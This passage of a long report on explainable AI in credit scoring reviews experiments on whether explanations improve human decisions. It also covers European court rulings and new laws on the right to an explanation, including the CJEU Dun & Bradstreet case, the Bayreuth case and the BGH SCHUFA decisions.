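| A comparison of pilates with the exercise this person would have chosen | yes | yes | yes |

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had no group like those in the second and third rows. It was also too small to reliably detect the difference between predicted and random foils, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment needs roughly 230 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, and this one had about 125 on average. It also tested people straight after the assisted tasks, so a new experiment should test them again some weeks later. The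 new experiment should also use the right answer as the foil in some of the tasks where the AI is wrong, to show whether a contrast can help people notice the mistake.

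## Experiments on decisions and actions

People can understand an explanation and still decide as they would have without it. An explanation helps the loan officer if it leads to more loans for people who will repay and fewer for people who won't. It helps Ana if she gets a loan or overturns a mistaken refusal. Researchers have run many experiments on people in the officer's position, but far fewer on people in Ana's.

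### Advice with and without reasons

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes while still using its good advice. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. For the books, people working alone were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, so each could have corrected some of the other's mistakes. Explanations made participants more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate, as Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*.

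Three years later, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from experiments on AI-assisted decisions, about half of which included explanations. Adding an explanation didn't significantly improve decisions, according to *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025).

Newer experiments have mostly found the same. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people approve or reject eight loan applications each. Some had no help, and some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. The rest also saw one of four explanations: similar past cases, a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual. The planned test found no significant differences in participants' accuracy. Counterfactuals came closest to significance (p = 0.015, against a threshold of 0.01), although participants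 found them harder to understand than feature attributions. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but they rely on analyses they ran after the planned test, so another experiment would have to confirm this.

One reason for these results may be that people don't read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

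The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that task, so participants had little reason to read on. Across all the tasks, they took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a problem for the loan officer, who is least likely to read the explanation when the model agrees. If the officer and the model make the same mistake about Ana, the explanation may be the only thing that could reveal it.

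### A second opinion instead of an explanation

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice with a method that needs no explanation. A person and an AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Suppose people are right with probability p_H and the AI with probability p_AI, and that their mistakes are independent. The accuracy of the tiebreak rule is then:

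p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. If each is right 80 percent of the time, the total is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or about 90 percent.

With ordinary advice, the person has to settle the disagreement alone. Across ten datasets in which the AI gave no explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of the cases where the AI alone was right, and kept their own answer in 80 percent of the cases where they alone were right. At these rates, the person in the example would be right in 0.64 + 0.16 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.34, or about 82 percent, of cases.

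The real advantage was smaller, about 4.5 percentage points, because people's mistakes aren't independent of the AI's. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

Berger and colleagues then compared the tiebreak rule with 16 conditions from experiments on explained advice, which contained more than 50,000 decisions. The rule was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. In one experiment, dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer. Explaining the AI's advice didn't make them more accurate, but the rule improved accuracy by three points.

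The three losses all came from a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right only 51 percent of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Because a tiebreaker who is close to guessing helps little, the formula gives an accuracy of about 70 percent, whereas accepting everything the AI suggested would have given 87 percent.

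The count of 11 out of 16 isn't based only on explained advice, though, because three of the hotel conditions showed people an explanation without the AI's answer, and one showed its answer and general accuracy without explaining the individual case. The rule also requires more work, since it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases in the ten datasets. A fairer comparison would also give people with AI advice a second opinion. Berger and colleagues calculated the results by pairing answers from existing experiments, so the results don't show how people would behave if they knew that someone else might settle the case.

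### What an explanation could be worth

An explanation can improve a decision only if there is room for improvement. Guo and colleagues measure this room. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves someone's expected performance on a particular task. They define three main quantities:

- theoretical value = R(files) − R(nothing)
- human-complementary value = R(files) − R(human decisions)
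- behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each kind of case turns out well and sees only what is in the brackets. The "human decisions" are the ones people make without the explanation. B is the average score of real people.

For example, suppose a loan officer has 100 applicants, 25 of each kind in the table, and gets one point for approving someone who would repay or refusing someone who wouldn't. The officer considers only open loans.

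| Applicants | Would repay | Ideal decision | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few loans, long payment record | 23 of 25 | approve | approve |
| Few loans, short payment record | 17 of 25 | approve | approve |
| Many loans, long payment record | 15 of 25 | approve | refuse |
| Many loans, short payment record | 5 of 25 | refuse | refuse |

Without the files, the best policy is to approve everyone, which is right for 60 of the 100 applicants. The ideal decisions are right for 23 + 17 + 15 + 20 = 75, so the theoretical value is 75 − 60 = 15 points. The officer is right for 23 + 17 + 10 + 20 = 70. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the officer's decisions couldn't do better than to copy them, so the human-complementary value is 75 − 70 = 5 points. If an explanation raised the officer's score to 72, its behavioural value would be two of those five points.

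The officer would learn nothing new from the explanation "This applicant has many open loans." The explanation "The long payment record counts in this applicant's favour" could correct the mistake in the third row, but it would be useless to a colleague who already considers payment records.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has the case file and the model's prediction. A program calculates the explanation from the file and the prediction, so it adds no information about the case. Explanations help real people because they don't use everything in the file.

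Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the experiments with hotel, beer and book reviews. In the hotel task, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for improvement. Accuracy rose by ten percentage points with heatmaps of the important words and by eight with examples of similar reviews. For beer and books, most of the explanations added almost nothing beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this before the experiment.

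But better decisions don't prove that people understood the explanation. In the hotel task, a heatmap that highlighted random words also raised accuracy by seven points, though it couldn't have shown anyone what was suspicious about a review. It may have made people follow the AI more often, which would have helped because the AI was right 87 percent of the time. The margins of error for the real and random heatmaps overlap, so most of the real heatmap's benefit may have come the same way.

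The method also needs cases with known outcomes. A lender only finds out whether someone repays if it lends to them, so it would have to estimate whether the people it refused would have repaid.

An explanation can also give people information about the model that no single case file contains. Daish and colleagues had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The researchers built the candidates' profiles so that each criminal history was equally common among men and women and among black and white candidates. Participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias when they saw the recommendations with the chart than when they decided alone.

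This is one of the more encouraging results, but the charts may have contributed little. The researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations, and adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone. The charts also showed simulated levels of bias rather than levels measured in a real model.

### Counterfactuals in use

Experiments on counterfactuals come closer to Ana's situation because participants often use them to improve a result of their own, though most of these results are imaginary. In Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues' game Alien Zoo, players choose plants to feed to creatures called Shubs. Players know nothing about Shubs beforehand, so they have to learn from the game. Suffian and colleagues report that players found the system easier to understand with counterfactuals than with no explanation.

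Kuhl and colleagues also found that players did better with counterfactuals that describe a better outcome than with ones that describe a worse outcome. The lender could truthfully tell Ana that she would have scored only 8 with three open loans, but telling her that she would have been approved with none shows her how to get the loan.

Suffian and colleagues adapted the game to compare two programs that generate counterfactuals. DiCE offers a varied set of alternatives, while UFCE searches within limits based on the user's feedback. Players who used UFCE did better at the task than players who used DiCE. They also understood the system better, reported more satisfaction and trust, and followed the program's suggestions more often.

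Only 70 of the 101 participants completed the experiment successfully, and 24 of these received no explanations, leaving 46 for the two programs together. If players who struggled with one program were more likely to drop out, the comparison would be misleading.

More control doesn't always help users. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues had 64 non-experts at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology explore a model through counterfactuals. One group could choose how heavily each input counted in the search and exclude some inputs. The computer varied these settings at random for a second group, and they stayed fixed for a third. Everyone could generate new counterfactuals as often as they liked.

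The groups didn't differ in how well they understood the model or how satisfied they were with the explanations. The people in control reported the most mental effort and frustration, while those with fixed settings felt they understood the model best. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that interactive explanations did better in some earlier studies because they gave people more information. Their own experiment gave the groups equivalent information.

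This may explain the difference from the Shub game, where the programs produced different suggestions. If so, Ana would benefit from advice that fits her circumstances, but not from running the search herself. However, the Karlsruhe experiment had about 21 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested understanding without asking anyone to make a decision.

Offering people more than one counterfactual seems to help them understand a model. Kölmel and colleagues describe a loan experiment by Clara Bove and colleagues in which participants who explored several counterfactuals understood the model better than those who saw one, although the participants hadn't applied for the loan themselves.

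Very few studies follow people after a real refusal. Participants can change a Shub's diet with a few clicks, but Ana would need months to repay her loans, and she might have to pay other bills first. Recourse algorithms guarantee at most that certain changes would work. To find out whether an explanation helps people make those changes, a lender could send refused applicants different letters at random and record who reapplied, what they had changed and who got a loan.

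### When an explanation persuades

Adapting an explanation means choosing facts and words that suit the reader. The main danger is that these choices can also make a wrong decision more convincing.

Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how persuasive wording affects decisions. They had 320 people predict either whether someone's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. A quarter saw no explanation, and the others saw one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

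Accuracy was similar in all four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and slightly more persuasive wording had a similar but less certain effect. Extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, worked less well. The researchers suggest that participants didn't find them convincing.

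An unplanned analysis showed why following the AI more often didn't make people more accurate. They followed its wrong predictions more often as well as its right ones, and much of the increase came from the wrong ones. Even a calm, sensible-sounding paragraph can have this effect, so a lender that avoids pushy language hasn't removed the danger.

The format of an explanation can also affect how persuasive it is. Spillner and colleagues presented the same kind of feature attribution as highlighting, a bar chart or a text. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds that they would switch to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from 2 to 22. Highlighting had no clear effect.

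The texts were especially convincing to people without AI experience. They switched to the AI's answer in 77 percent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. People with AI experience switched in 51 and 37 percent of these cases, respectively. These figures are descriptive and come from small groups, but they suggest a problem for designers, who often replace a chart with plain text to help novices. Novices may be the people least able to resist being persuaded by such text.

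Adapting the text to each person could make this worse. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which personalised messages were more persuasive, although Hackenburg and Margetts found in 2024 that political messages aimed at particular groups were no more persuasive than general ones. Marusich and colleagues didn't personalise their explanations, so their experiment doesn't measure the added risk.

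Persuasion can also discourage people from challenging a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, some received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the others received neither. The results appear in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026:

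| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | How the AI worked | How it reached its recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised participants' confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers found that confidence rose mainly because participants felt the court had treated them with respect.

*The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of Dutch criminal cases, found that defendants who felt fairly treated had weaker intentions to protest against the verdict. It suggests that fairer treatment could reduce the number and cost of appeals, but notes that intending to appeal is only probably related to appealing, not the same thing.

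But fewer appeals are an improvement only if the people who give up had no good grounds to appeal. If a court got a case wrong, a respectful explanation that persuades the defendant to accept the ruling leaves the mistake uncorrected. The Dublin figures don't distinguish between people who had good grounds and people who didn't. An experiment could do so by giving people explanations of both sound and faulty rulings. A good explanation would make them less likely to appeal against the sound rulings and more likely to appeal against the faulty ones.

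The lender could test its letters in the same way. A letter that made Ana less likely to complain about a correct refusal could save her time. But if it also made her less likely to complain when one of her listed loans was a clerical error, it would harm her, even if she liked it.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

In 2023, Miller proposed evaluative AI, a form of decision support that starts with the possibilities the user is considering and gives the evidence for and against each. Most systems recommend an answer and then give reasons for it, but an evaluative system doesn't have to recommend anything.

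A loan officer might suspect that Ana will struggle to repay. The system would show that her two open loans support this and that her income counts against it. The officer could then ask about the opposite possibility, or whether her file contains a mistake. This is contrastive explanation in which the user chooses the foils. It should make overreliance less likely because there is no recommendation to follow. A designer could still mislead people by leaving out evidence.

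Thao Le, Miller and colleagues built a system of this kind and tested it against one that gave recommendations. People who saw evidence for and against their own hypotheses decided more accurately and relied less on the AI. They were slightly more prone to underreliance, or failing to use correct help.

Other researchers have tested parts of the idea. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw explanations without recommendations before deciding. People who enjoy demanding thinking learned more from this than people who don't. People also learned from the predicted foils in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but they saw recommendations too.

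One drawback of starting with the user's own hypothesis is that people can become attached to it. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the odds that someone would switch to the AI's answer fell by 18 percent with each doubling of the time they had spent on their first choice. People may have been more attached to choices they had thought about for longer, or had better reasons for them. An officer who has already decided that Ana won't repay could look only for evidence that supports this, unless the system shows the evidence against it without being asked.

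## Evidence from courts and deployed systems

Unlike most of the people in these experiments, those who go to court over a refused contract have something of their own at stake.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court records as CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The dispute led to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

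CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People subject to automated decisions are entitled to this under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agency challenged the order, arguing that it didn't have to disclose any more because of a trade secret. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this didn't enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

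The agency sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again. This time the court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

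There were good reasons to check the agency's account. The score it disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but according to the Vienna court, the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. If that is right, the agency explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal of her contract. The mismatch was noticeable only because such a good score did not fit the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score with an equally false account of it, she would have had no reason to doubt the account.

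### What the judgment requires and what it suggests

The Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian judgment. It held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The CJEU sets these requirements:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to the person's data.
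- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

If the Vienna court confirmed that the result the agency gave CK differed from the result of the actual profiling, the agency also had to explain why.

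In its judgment, the CJEU is much more cautious about counterfactuals. It says the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. A national court may therefore accept this kind of explanation, but the CJEU doesn't require one. It also doesn't say that the differences must be ones the person could bring about.

A letter giving Ana the neural network's 10,601 numbers would clearly fail the requirements. "With no open loans, we would have approved you" is concise and easy to understand, but it leaves out that the lender also used her income and payment history, so on its own it might fail the requirement that she can understand which data the lender used. A list of how the result would have changed with each input would be safer.

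The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than the English text of the judgment. It says people must be able to understand which data the company used "and how". The press release isn't binding, but German judges have since read the requirement the same way.

The CJEU also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, which the CJEU held EU law doesn't allow. A judge might therefore see the formula even if CK doesn't, and could check whether a short explanation is faithful to it.

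### The score without each item

Two months later, a German court ordered the kind of explanation the CJEU had suggested. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them had rejected her, mostly without giving reasons. The regional court ordered the credit agency to state, for each score it had sent to these companies, what the score would have been without each item of data.

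The judges thought this would help her avoid behaviour that lowered her score. They said a formula would be useless to her but valuable to anyone who wanted the agency's trade secrets. They also foresaw that listing items one at a time could mislead. If a file contains two missed payments and either one alone lowers the score to the same level, removing one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The court therefore ordered the agency to group similar items in such cases and state what the score would be without the whole group.

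But the order doesn't define what "without" an item means. For a missed payment, it presumably means that the payment was never missed. For an income or a payment history, it is less clear. Ana's lender could set the missing input to zero or replace it with the average applicant's value, which in the earlier SHAP example was 3,000 euros, six years or one loan. Her actual score is 12:

| Input left out | Score if the input is set to zero | Score if it is set to the average |
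|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 10 |
| Payment history | 0 | 18 |
| Open loans | 20 | 16 |

Ana's payment history raised her score by 12 points in the first column and lowered it by six in the second. Both columns follow the formula exactly and arguably comply with the order. If Ana received the first, she might conclude that her payment history was her greatest strength and needed no improvement.

The order also covers items the woman can't change, such as an old missed payment, though the list could still help her spot a wrong entry.

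The court awarded her €3,000 for feeling powerless because she didn't know which data counted for or against her or how she should behave. It thought she might well have been refused even if the agency had followed the rules, so the case provides no evidence that a better explanation would have got her a loan.

### The letters SCHUFA sent

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that, by its own account, holds data on about 68 million people. In 2023 it sent letters to four people who later sued it for a fuller explanation. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, describes the letters using the written judgments. Each letter listed the data SCHUFA had stored about the person, followed by a table of the scores it had sent to companies in the previous twelve months. Each row gave the date, the name of the score, its value, a rating level and the probability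 that the person would meet their obligations. Each row also gave risk ratings for several types of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity and length of credit history.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these letters, dated 4 October 2023. The man who received it had a "base score" of 20.22 percent. The probabilities SCHUFA had calculated for a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and the letter didn't explain why. SCHUFA calculates different scores for different industries and kinds of business, which might account for some of the range, but he couldn't have known that from the table.

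Unlike the unexplained refusals that the woman in Bayreuth received, the letter contained plenty of information, most of it specific to him. But it showed only the results of the calculation, with plus and minus signs to rate each type of data. A similar letter to Ana might show a plus for income and a minus each for payment history and open loans. She would know which way each input had counted, but not what the lender had compared it with or whether the two minuses outweighed the plus.

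Other recipients seem to have had a similar experience. According to law professor Blasek (2025), people who ask SCHUFA for information get a lot of general material and a rough description of the method, such as "logistic regression", but not the weight of each piece of information. This evidence doesn't come from a random sample of letters, though, and people who sue are probably less satisfied than most.

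### What SCHUFA has to explain

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, decided the four cases on 21 October 2026. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weight of the criteria that influenced the scores "most strongly" and to explain how meaningful the scores were. The BGH overturned these orders and sent the cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but much of the court's reasoning favours the people who sued.

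The BGH first asked when a person has a right to an explanation. In a 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU had ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a company draws heavily on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Dresden court thought it didn't matter whether the score had harmed the person. The BGH disagreed, so the Dresden court now has to check whether each score did. The base score may not qualify, because SCHUFA says it calculates that score only for the person's own information and doesn't send it to companies.

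People turned down by a bank can rarely prove that their credit score was the reason. The appeal court in Nuremberg had nevertheless put the burden of proof on the applicant, reasoning that the credit agency couldn't see how its customers made decisions either (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). The BGH rejected this approach, which several other appeal courts had shared. It held that if SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavourable decision around the same time, courts should presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

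The 2023 letter wasn't good enough where the score was decisive. Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its rating of each type of data, how it weighs the types against one another, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores. It doesn't have to disclose a complex formula or every step of the calculation, but it can't refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. If the secret is real, a court or authority must weigh the interests on each side.

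These requirements are harder to separate than they sound. If Ana's lender disclosed its weights of 2, 3 and −4, it would reveal the whole formula. A rough ranking would protect the secret better, but the lender could honestly rank the factors in at least two ways. Open loans have the largest weight per unit, at four points each. Compared with the average applicant, however, Ana lost more points for her payment history (six) than for her loans (four). Telling her that "open loans carry the most weight" would be true in the first sense but misleading in the second, so the lender would have to say what its ranking measures.

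### An explanation only after a refusal

The lawyers' and journalists' accounts of the ruling differ over how much the claimants gained. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier burden of proof but objects that people must suffer a disadvantage before they can find out how SCHUFA weighs their data. She argues that this reduces a right to control one's own data to a way of limiting damage after the fact.

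The objection is strong for someone in Ana's position. If she wants to know what to do before she applies for a loan, an explanation she can demand only after a refusal comes too late. The wording of the GDPR might have allowed a broader reading, since it requires meaningful information "at least" in cases of automated decision-making. But the CJEU ties the right mainly to contesting a decision, and Ana has no decision to contest until she is refused.

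A new German law may meet much of the objection. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the ruling. The Bundestag committee's April report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), contains its text. Anyone who produces such scores must tell the people concerned, on request, which of their data and which criteria went into the score, how the most influential criteria were weighted, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. The text doesn't limit this duty to cases where someone was refused.

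The new law could be difficult to enforce. The BGH sent the claimants back to reword two of their demands because "most strongly" and "how meaningful" were too vague for a court order. The new law uses the same two expressions, so a person who copies them into a claim may have the same problem. The law also doesn't specify how to measure influence.

### Who owes whom an explanation

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers lenders' credit checks, and Germany's law to implement it took effect on the same day as Section 37a. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to organisations that make decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that score individuals' credit. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying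 the act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

In the UK, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since February 2026. In the US, lenders' duty to give reasons for a refusal comes from Regulation B. The table compares the duties:

| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | a person whom the decision significantly affects, on request | the procedure and principles actually applied |
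| German Section 37a | whoever produces the score | the person scored, on request | data, criteria, main weights, meaning of the score, recipients |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | the lender | a consumer whose credit check involved automated processing, on request | the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation using the system | a person who considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, on request | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
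| UK GDPR, Article 22C | the organisation responsible for the decision | a person subject to a significant, solely automated decision | information about the decision |
| US Regulation B | the lender | a refused applicant, automatically or on request | the specific main reasons |

None of these laws expressly requires the explainer to say what the person could change to get a different result. Several of them give people a right to respond, to contest the decision or to have a human review it, so their main purpose is to help people challenge a decision rather than meet the model's criteria.

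The US rule is the oldest of these duties and comes closest to requiring a short list of causes. But under its official commentary, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Applicants are likely to misread such notices. One that lists only "monthly income" would comply even for the applicant in Cheon and colleagues' data who needed to earn *less*.

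In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders couldn't avoid giving specific reasons by using a model too complex to explain. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the GDPR the same way. The US duty to give reasons comes from a regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew its guidance.

### Reasons for the criteria

In the spring of 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score, which it presents as more transparent. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes complaints about the score that advice centres received between March and May. The centres recorded especially striking cases, so the report can't show how common any complaint was.

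Some of the complaints were about missing explanations. One person whose rating had fallen couldn't tell which factors had lowered it or how to raise it. Another asked specific questions but received only a general description of the method. A third was told that the score was correct and couldn't be changed.

Other people knew exactly what had counted against them and wanted to know why it should count. One had lost points for switching providers to save money. Another asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the short housing and contract history of someone his age as a risk. They were asking for a justification, which gives grounds for deciding in that way. An explanation in the narrow sense describes how the system reached its result, so a more detailed one wouldn't have answered them.

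There is a good case for requiring justifications as well. People who contest a decision often argue that a criterion is unfair or irrelevant, and even an exact description of the criterion doesn't give the reasons for using it. Ana can see from the lender's formula that she loses four points for each open loan, but not why she should. She can also understand a justification without following the mathematics, so the lender can still give one when the model is too complex to describe briefly.

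But a justification can't replace an explanation of the individual result. Suppose the lender proves that people with more open loans default more often. That would be a sound reason for the penalty, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in Ana's file. A company could also send everyone the same well-argued justification without looking at their files. The CJEU guards against this by requiring companies to explain the procedure "actually applied".

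It also matters who checks the justification. In the Bayreuth case, the credit agency answered the question about the flat by saying that people who move frequently often miss payments or are hard for creditors to reach. The court accepted this because the woman hadn't disputed it, but she probably didn't have the data to do so. Someone with access to the repayment records, such as a regulator or an independent expert, could better test such a claim.

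Under the BGH's reading, the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model. Section 37a goes further by allowing scores to use only data that are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. It also bans some data, including age, sex, names and address data, so an applicant no longer has to show that her age is a bad reason for a low score. It is less clear whether the ban on address data covers how often someone has moved. The Bayreuth judges had doubted that "address data" in the woman's claim included the number of her previous addresses.
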